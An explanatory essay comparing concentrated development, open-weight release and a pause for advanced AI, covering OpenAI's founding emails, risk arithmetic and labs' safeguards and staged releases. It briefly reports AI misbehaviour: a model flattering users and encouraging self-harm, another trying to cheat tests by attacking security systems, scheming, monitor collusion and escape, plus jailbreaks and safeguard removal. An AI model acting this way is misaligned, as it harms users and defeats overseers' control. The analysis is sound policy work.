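# Who should build advanced AI: a few careful firms, everyone, or no one until it is shown to be safe

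## The three options and where the choice came from

People who regard advanced AI as dangerous disagree about who should build it, and their answers fall roughly into three groups. Under *concentrated development*, a few large firms build the most capable systems, fit them with safeguards and keep control of them. Under *open diffusion*, developers release capable models for anyone to run and modify, and give up control over them. Under a *pause*, no one builds more capable models until an agreed safety standard is met. Many people combine these views. They may want open release for most models and tight control for a few, or want governments to prepare for a pause without starting one. Some prefer *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

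Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download.

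An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, though many people call it that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that an open-source model must come with its weights, the code that produced them, and information about the training data. Few well-known releases meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about data. A Swiss public consortium, however, published its national model with weights, data and training code. Someone who has only the weights can run and adapt a model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from.

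*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and banning accounts. They address both misuse and loss of control. *Misuse* is people using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computers. *Loss of control* is an AI system causing harm by acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, covers the two in separate chapters and places loss of control under malfunctions. People who worry mostly about misuse will ask who has access to a model, while those who worry mostly about loss of control may think that building it is already dangerous, whoever holds it afterwards.

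### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, and this gives the developer most of its power over the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), it lets the developer identify its customers, watch for misuse, block requests, enforce its terms of use, and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version.

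OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in 2025, because every existing copy would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month.

Safeguards also weaken once a model's weights are public. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model and screen its inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Others, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, are part of the weights. Users can remove these by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, and people have already shared thousands of text models altered this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so protection against tampering can at best make removal burdensome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on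 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains a similar judgement that the risks of a released model spread across borders and irreversibly, and that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

A developer that plans an open release therefore has to do most of its safety work beforehand. For example, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or offer limited access and watch how people use the model before publishing the weights.

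None of this makes a closed model safe. Attackers can steal its weights or trick it into ignoring its training, and its developer may monitor misuse poorly. A closed model is also harder for outsiders to study. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could examine a nearly frontier-level system for themselves.

### Who builds frontier models and who releases weights

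In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell access to closed models. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on one widely used index of model capability on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla estimated that the open-weight models were about four months behind.

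Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, build most of the leading open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. So for American policymakers, the question of openness is partly a question about China. Companies also don't divide neatly into open and closed, since OpenAI releases both kinds of model.

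### The argument over OpenAI's openness

The three-way choice doesn't seem to come from any single text, but its parts appear close together in the private emails that preceded OpenAI. These later came out through a lawsuit and are collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would use general AI for "individual empowerment", and said this distributed version of the future seemed the safest. Altman had thus considered stopping and dismissed it, then argued for a careful new builder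 and for wide distribution as if the two belonged together.

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. The version now on its website says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The press release that Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch had "as is possible safely" instead, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. One adverb is weak evidence, but it suggests that the founders had reservations from the start. The emails also suggest this. In June Altman expected a continuing conversation about which work to open-source, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release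 of any technology that might endanger humanity.

In public, the founders made a simpler case. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether an open AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and that many AIs in many people's hands would hold back the occasional bad actor. He thought the greater danger was a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

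The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of developer. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins unless the best researchers all join Dr. Good and pull ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the testing. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

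He stated the two conditions his argument rested on. The first was a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability so fast that nobody has time to react. The second was that powerful AI would be difficult to control. He accepted that if progress turned out to be slow and control easy, the main worry would be who owned the AIs, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. He was more dismissive of the fear of concentrated power. He argued that governments break up monopolies, and that even a world run by Google would be better than extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay because it relies on governments acting in time, while the rest of the argument depends on the possibility that events may move too fast for anyone to do so.

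On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court records sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his OpenAI co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's research director. Sutskever replied within the hour, restating the argument accurately and not disputing it. He wrote that OpenAI should expect "to start being less open" as AI drew nearer. The "open" in the company's name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied, "Yup".

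OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company, as evidence that he had never thought the mission required open-sourcing advanced AI. The main text of its post cut the quotation off just before the remark about recruitment. The email is good evidence of what Sutskever and Musk thought three weeks after the launch, but not of how the public or the researchers who joined understood "open". The announcement had given them reason to understand it differently. Brockman was a little more candid two months later, when he wrote to a *Wired* fact-checker that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

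No court has settled whether OpenAI broke a promise. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer argued that the company had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before jurors could weigh its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

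Meanwhile, people who agreed about the danger disagreed about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed this disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community, and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. Bill Hibbard (2016), a computer scientist campaigning for transparency, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, which a careless reader of published research would presumably lack.

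### Why Alexander changed his mind

Alexander now largely agrees on that point. He described himself as neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He wrote that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know about computing power, training and scaling. They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. It turned out that people who download a model can use it but, in his words, "not improve upon it".

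OpenAI had made a similar correction. In February 2016 Sutskever still told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that massive computing clusters helped but mattered less. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders had realised by early 2017 that general AI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year. This weakened the case against publishing research, since a published method is little use to someone who cannot afford to train with it. It also pushed OpenAI towards investors and a for-profit structure.

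Alexander's explanation needs some qualification. His 2015 essay did give Dr. Amoral a supercomputer, but it left out how few people would ever have one large enough. The meaning of "open" has also changed. In 2015 the founders were talking mainly about papers, code and patents, whereas an open-weight release today provides a finished model whose expensive training the developer has already paid for. The cost of computing still stops most recipients from training a more capable successor, but it does much less to stop them from using the model they have or removing its safeguards. Expensive training therefore does more to limit the risk of a runaway race than the risk of misuse.

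Alexander is also neutral for tactical reasons. He does not expect open weights to last. He argues that nobody can yet make AI systems reliably safe, so open releases are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies did find one, dangerous open models would still arrive about six months later, which would leave time to prepare. He expects smaller disasters from misuse to come first and frighten governments into acting, whereas an AI planning to seize power would avoid giving any warning. He would rather use limited political influence to address the danger of an AI seizing power. He also thinks the advocates of open weights have a point, because a downloaded model can belong to its user in a way that a rented one cannot.

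He acknowledges that biological attacks are very rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before AI makes a very large one possible. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should cause enough alarm. He presents this as a guess about how criminals and governments will behave.

### Three statements in five days

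The disagreement became public in late July 2026. On 24 July a group of technology companies defended open-weight models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described these and other statements from that month as "competing theories of danger".

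Support for the three statements overlapped. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signed, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. None of the statements asked for one of the options in its pure form. Amodei rejected a ban on open weights, the employees wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown, and the companies acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

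Critics sometimes call the second option "open diffusion without safeguards", but its advocates reject that description. The companies behind the July letter argue that open weights let many more people find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, and that testing before release should decide the question.

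## What each option gains and what it gives up

In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez observe that people who all want innovation, democratic accountability and no catastrophe still reach very different conclusions about who should build advanced AI. Their list, slightly adapted, gives three goals for comparing the options. *Avoiding catastrophe* means preventing misuse or loss of control from causing harm so large that the world could not recover. *Keeping power dispersed* means that no firm, government or small group can use AI to impose its will on everyone else. *Getting the benefits soon* matters because, for example, the later new medicines arrive, the fewer people alive today they will help.

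On a first reading, each option promises two of these goals and gives up one.

| Option | Avoiding catastrophe | Keeping power dispersed | Getting the benefits soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated development | Promises | Gives up | Promises |
| Open diffusion | Gives up | Promises | Promises |
| Pause | Promises | Promises | Gives up |

The goals conflict because of present circumstances. If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, open release would cost much less in safety. If they could quickly establish that a system was safe, a pause would cost little time. (The journalist Sebastian Mallaby uses the phrase "AI trilemma" for something else in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. He means the difficulty American policymakers have in staying ahead of China, calming an anxious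 public and keeping innovation alive all at once.)

### Testing the table

Concentrated development avoids catastrophe only if the firms can control what they build. Keeping a model's weights private helps a firm prevent misuse, but does much less to prevent loss of control, since an AI system could escape control inside the firm that built it. David Wood, writing as dw2 (2024), argues in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* that even one carefully chosen group, free of competitors, might build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) that discards the principles the group tried to give it or escapes from a supposedly secure facility.

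Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He argues that current models show "bounded misalignment". They cheat on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but they don't covertly pursue an unrelated goal of their own. If so, developers can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will collude. Barak accepts that scheming might still appear as models improve, and says it "remains to be seen" whether misalignment will shrink or grow. How safe concentrated development would be therefore depends on an open technical question, and on whether competing firms will take the time to answer it.

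The tradeoffs also depend on the number of firms. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging all Western efforts to build general AI into a single project. Merging them would end the race among them but concentrate power further, and the effect on a race with China is unclear. Having a few firms is a compromise between one project and many, though the firms may still race each other.

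Concentrated development could also bring benefits soon, but it lets the firms decide who receives them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced AI.

Open diffusion disperses power less than the table suggests, since most people who download a model cannot afford to train its successor. Asawa and Gonzalez also point out that releasing a frontier model would raise the full safety problem, while releasing only weaker models would avoid it but leave the most powerful systems with the same few firms. The closer an open model is to the frontier, therefore, the more power it disperses and the more danger it poses.

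Advocates of openness would also dispute the table's first column. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam argues that a world where almost everyone has powerful AI would be safer, because billions of people could respond to accidents and attacks. He adds that concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. One of his readers replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample. Naam is right that tyranny can itself be a catastrophe, so the first two goals overlap, but this alone doesn't show that open release makes the other catastrophes less likely.

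A pause keeps power only as dispersed as it is now. It would stop the leading firms from moving further ahead, but they would keep their models, chips and money, and the countries that host them would keep their advantage. Governments might also exempt their armed forces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such an exemption would push AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight, and that a strong enforcement agency could become oppressive. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause makes a later, sudden jump in capability more likely, and that such a jump could give one or a few AIs immense power.

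Yet some people favour a pause partly because they fear concentrated power. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* supports pausing and argues that superintelligence would, by default, end liberal democracy. A slowdown could also change who holds power while it lasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would require a second policy on top of the delay.

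Waiting would not affect everyone equally either. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from superintelligence arriving early, and that those who are comfortable and healthy would lose less by waiting.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Open diffusion increases the number of people who can use a capable model without supervision. Suppose that *N* actors hold such a model, and that each has the same independent probability *q* of causing a catastrophe during some period. One actor causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them together cause none with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

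1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If five firms each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 4.9%. If a thousand actors each carry a 0.1% risk, a tenth of each firm's, the total is 63%. To lower that total to 4.9%, each actor's risk would need to be about 0.005%, one two-hundredth of each firm's.

The total risk also grows over time. If each firm's risk is 1% per year, the combined risk from the five firms reaches 39.5% after ten years, so limiting development to a few firms isn't enough if they keep taking the same risk.

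The formula can mislead because real risks are rarely independent. If a thousand people run copies of the same model and the danger comes from a flaw in the model, either every copy has the flaw or none does. In the extreme case, where all thousand fail together or not at all, the total risk is only 0.1%. In a milder case, there is a 50% chance that the model is harmless in anyone's hands and a 50% chance that each actor has an independent 0.2% risk. The average risk per actor is still 0.1%, but the total falls from 63% to 43%.

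Actors also differ in what they can do. A popular open-weight model may have millions of downloads, but very few of the people behind them could cause a catastrophe or would want to, so putting the number of downloads into the formula would wrongly make disaster look certain. But a low average risk can hide the danger from a few actors who have the model, even if nearly everyone else is harmless. If 990 of the thousand actors pose no risk and the other ten pose a risk of 10% each, the average is still 0.1%, but the total risk is 65%.

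Wide release adds defenders as well as attackers, so each actor's risk, *q*, may fall as the number of actors, *N*, rises. If ten times as many people hold a model and each becomes ten times less dangerous, the total risk stays almost the same. Ten thousand actors at 0.01% each again give 63%. Wide release reduces the total risk only if better defences lower each actor's risk faster than the number of actors grows.

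Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that developers should spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because creating a pathogen can take less time than developing a cure. They think attackers also have the advantage against power grids and water systems, which can run unpatched software for years, but that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are more resilient.

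Barak's essay on Windows on Theory is more optimistic about software. He expects cheap AI programmers to fix bugs that companies now neglect, and AI agents to do round-the-clock security work for small organisations. He is less sure about biology. He also argues that if more computing power produces more intelligence, defenders could stay ahead of attackers by having more of it. This would be a reason to disperse models only if responsible actors still held most of the computing power.

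### When well-meaning actors misjudge

Even if most humans are good, as Altman argued when OpenAI launched, having many actors is still a problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, each person mistakes it for a good one with probability *p*, and the chance that at least one of the *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the same formula as before, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest misjudgement.

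The effect appears even in small groups. Suppose people's errors in estimating an action's value follow a bell curve, and the true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about half. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. His rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

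Publishing weights fits this pattern closely. If four laboratories have similar models and three judge them too dangerous to release, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all four, which can lead to too many releases. The decision to train a more capable model works the same way, so a small group of firms can also suffer from the curse. The curse applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The party most pessimistic about the treaty then decides, which can lead to too few agreements to pause.

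Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could do this by sharing information, voting, following an institution's decision or demanding a stronger case before acting. In one of their calculations, a person deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, while four people who cannot communicate should each act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. National law solves only part of the problem. If each country sets its own rules, the country most favourable to an action will allow it, and if one country allows the release of open weights, people everywhere else may be able to download the model.

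There are good objections to this. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. They allow that acting alone may have done more good than harm in history, because other pressures made it too rare. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such action more generally, and *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational people would correct for it, but doubt that real people can do the calculation.

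Much depends on whether AI developers are already too timid, which seems unlikely given commercial competition. Competition also gives them motives besides the common good, and the model leaves those motives out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The example below uses invented numbers to compare the options by *loss*, the expected share of the future's value that an option destroys. A loss of 100% would mean extinction or something equally bad.

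Under concentrated development, let *r* be the loss from catastrophes and *k* the loss from a few firms holding too much power:

*r* + *k* = 10% + 5% = 15%

Under open diffusion, suppose that a thousand actors each have a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 = 18.1%

For a pause, let *b* be the cost of each year of delay and *T* the number of years. At 0.5% a year for ten years, *bT* is 5%. The pause holds with probability *h*, here 70%, and leaves a remaining risk *a* of 2% when development resumes. If it breaks, the loss *L* is 20%, which is worse than under concentrated development because less careful developers may by then have taken the lead:

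*bT* + *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *L* = 5% + 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 12.4%

The pause has the smallest loss here, but changing one number at a time can change the result.

| Assumptions | Concentrated development | Open diffusion | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15% | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| The pause has only a 40% chance of holding | 15% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Each open actor's risk halves to 0.01% | 15% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

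Concentrated development does best if the pause has less than about a 56% chance of holding. If instead each actor's risk halves, from one chance in 5,000 to one in 10,000, open diffusion does best. Nobody can measure the danger of a typical model user that precisely, so two people could agree on every goal and formula here and still prefer different options.

Among other simplifications, the example treats the harm from delay as one number, though it depends on whose future counts. Someone who cares equally about all the generations that might ever live will see ten years as a tiny part of a very long future, so *bT* is close to zero and the loss from the pause falls to 7.4%. Someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom does in this analysis, will judge the harm to be much greater, since many of those people will die while they wait.

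The quantities also affect one another. A longer pause allows more safety research, which should reduce *a*, but it also gives the agreement more time to break down. The formula counts ten years of delay even if the pause fails after two. The example counts the harm of concentrated power only for concentrated development, although a pause with a powerful enforcement agency might cause some of that harm too. It treats the thousand open actors as independent and identical, and it leaves out defenders and smaller disasters that might frighten governments into acting. It also treats the choice as final, although people can often change course.

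### Which choices can be undone

A developer can publish a model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. When publishing and withholding look equally good, this is a reason to wait, because new evidence may show which is better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies this reasoning to individual models, proposing that developers make each one more open in stages as it is shown to be safe.

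Bostrom uses a model of safety testing to show the value of waiting for evidence. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous a new system is. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, with a new test each time the risk falls by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly, but the test cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, a policy of launching early after several passes and waiting longer after failures does better than one that ignores the results. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

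Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, extend the argument from models to government policy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards extinction as a likely result of the present course. They want frontier development to halt worldwide eventually, but they accept that the political will is missing. They mainly ask governments to build the means to stop, which they call an "Off Switch", so that a halt remains possible. They warn that spreading powerful AI, if it can help with AI research, would let more groups continue frontier development and make a later pause harder to coordinate.

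A pause is harder to maintain when more developers are able to break it. If ten developers could each break it independently, each must have no more than about a 3.5% chance of doing so for the pause to have a 70% chance of holding. With twenty developers, each with the same 3.5% chance, the pause's chance of holding drops to 49%. Releasing models openly might therefore weaken a later pause, but only if the people who download them can also get the computing power to improve them.

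Closed development can have permanent results too, such as the theft of a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people lose control of a very capable AI, they cannot go back to a safer arrangement. The same may be true if a government uses AI to monopolize power and build a surveillance state. Releasing a weak model is also permanent but may do little harm, so it matters how much damage a mistake could do, as well as whether anyone can reverse it.

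Delay can also eliminate options. Someone who dies while waiting for a treatment gains nothing when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Leaders who are neither very old nor very ill might always prefer more delay, and their successors might feel the same. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. The earlier essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

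A pause may make it harder to pause again. Bostrom notes that chips and algorithms could keep improving while AI development stands still, so progress might be explosive once the pause ends. In an extreme case, ordinary consumer computers would become powerful enough to run dangerous models, and no government could control them. A pause that comes too early can also reduce support for another one among people who think the first was pointless.

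### Other ways to divide the choice

Other writers divide the choice differently. Naam describes only two futures, a "Singleton" world with one extremely powerful AI and a "Plural" world with many. This scheme leaves out both a pause and a group of competing firms. Barak's essay on Windows on Theory uses a scale that runs from control to distribution. He points out that a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. Restricting access, for example, helps against misuse but can concentrate power. His scale is more useful for judging particular policies than for deciding whether anyone should build the next model at all.

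Hendrycks and colleagues criticise three strategies that look similar to the options here but are more extreme:

- Their *hands-off* strategy is open release with no required testing and no limits on selling chips, even to adversaries. They argue that it would arm terrorists and hostile states.
- Their *moratorium* is a voluntary halt, either at once or when tests reveal dangerous abilities such as hacking. They object that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that without a way to check compliance each side would continue in secret.
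- Their *monopoly* is usually a single government project that tries to gain lasting dominance over the world. They think rivals would see it coming and attack it before it could succeed.

They propose instead that rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, and keep advanced chips and weapon-capable AI from terrorists. Their criticisms apply only partly to the options here. Many supporters of open weights accept some testing, and an enforced pause would not depend on voluntary restraint. Concentrated development by several private firms, which is closest to the present situation, doesn't match any of the three strategies they criticize.

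Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios that differ mainly in what governments do. In the first, governments build an off switch and eventually halt development. In the second, the United States runs a national project to win the race. In the third, called "light-touch", private firms continue with little interference. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They rate each scenario for four kinds of risk, including "lock-in", in which harmful values or a dictatorship become permanent.

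| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

This division treats war as a separate risk, while the three goals above count it as part of catastrophe. But the light-touch scenario combines firms that keep their weights private with firms that release them, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two. The ratings are also the judgements of two people who already favour a halt. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but still rate its risks as mostly low, which amounts to assuming that it works. In the worked example, this would be like setting the chance that the pause holds at 100%, which gives it a loss of only 7%.

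Wood, on dw2, classifies the options by how many organisations may build superintelligence. The world could let many try and urge them to be careful, allow only one, forbid everyone from taking the specific steps that lead to superintelligence, or forbid all major improvements in AI. The scheme has no separate category for open weights, but it shows that "pause" can mean either of the last two options. Wood thinks countries would accept a ban on superintelligence more readily than a ban on all major improvements, because they could still improve what he calls passive AI and use it for medicine and clean energy. They would lose much of this under the stricter ban.

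Wood would begin with the ban on superintelligence. If scientists became better at predicting what new systems can do, countries could allow one supervised international project. If the science went badly, they could stop all major improvements. He argues that a pause could last longer than sceptics expect, because specialised AI could help inspectors detect secret projects and people would lose interest in building something they understood to be dangerous. The plan needs the participating countries, including the United States and China, to agree each time on whether the science has gone well or badly.

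## Careful development by a few firms

Concentrated development relies on firms to find out how dangerous a model is before many people can use it, and then to limit its use based on the danger. The leading firms follow similar steps. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test each new model for them, and add safeguards. They then give a few trusted users access first, watch how people use the model, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

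### From threshold to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

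A written threshold is useful mainly because the firm sets it before knowing how much money a particular model could make. A firm that waited until it had a valuable new product could easily persuade itself that the danger was acceptable.

To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers run automated benchmarks and have experts try to draw out its full capabilities. They usually switch off the safeguards to see what the underlying model can do. This makes the tests risky, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

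At the Critical level, OpenAI requires protection against people who use the model for attacks and against attacks the model makes on its own. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI adds separate filters and checks on suspicious accounts. Testers also gave both models very difficult hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

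OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### One model, sold as Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

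Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that this was a quick change for a model Anthropic had considered too disruptive to release. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

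Fable's main safeguards are *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic said at launch that they cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, training another model on Fable's outputs. When a classifier detects such a request, an older, weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The biology classifiers were deliberately crude. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough. The new model was good at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy, and a similar skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate researchers until it could vet some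 of them.

Users often find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before they spread. It therefore began keeping all traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks show up only across many requests.

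Anthropic has kept the same two-part arrangement since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

The firm has also shown that it can withdraw a model. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June on government orders and later restored them (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). No developer could withdraw an open-weight model this way.

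Vetting is less dependable. Tom's Hardware reported that a small group of unauthorised people gained access to the restricted Mythos. They gave it only harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. Monitoring for dangerous requests can easily miss people who have not yet made any.

Anthropic also judged for itself when its safeguards were ready. The nine weeks between April and June gave it time to build better classifiers, as supporters of staged release would hope. But no rival had to wait as long, and Anthropic openly wanted to release Fable quickly as well as safely.

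### The argument for taking part

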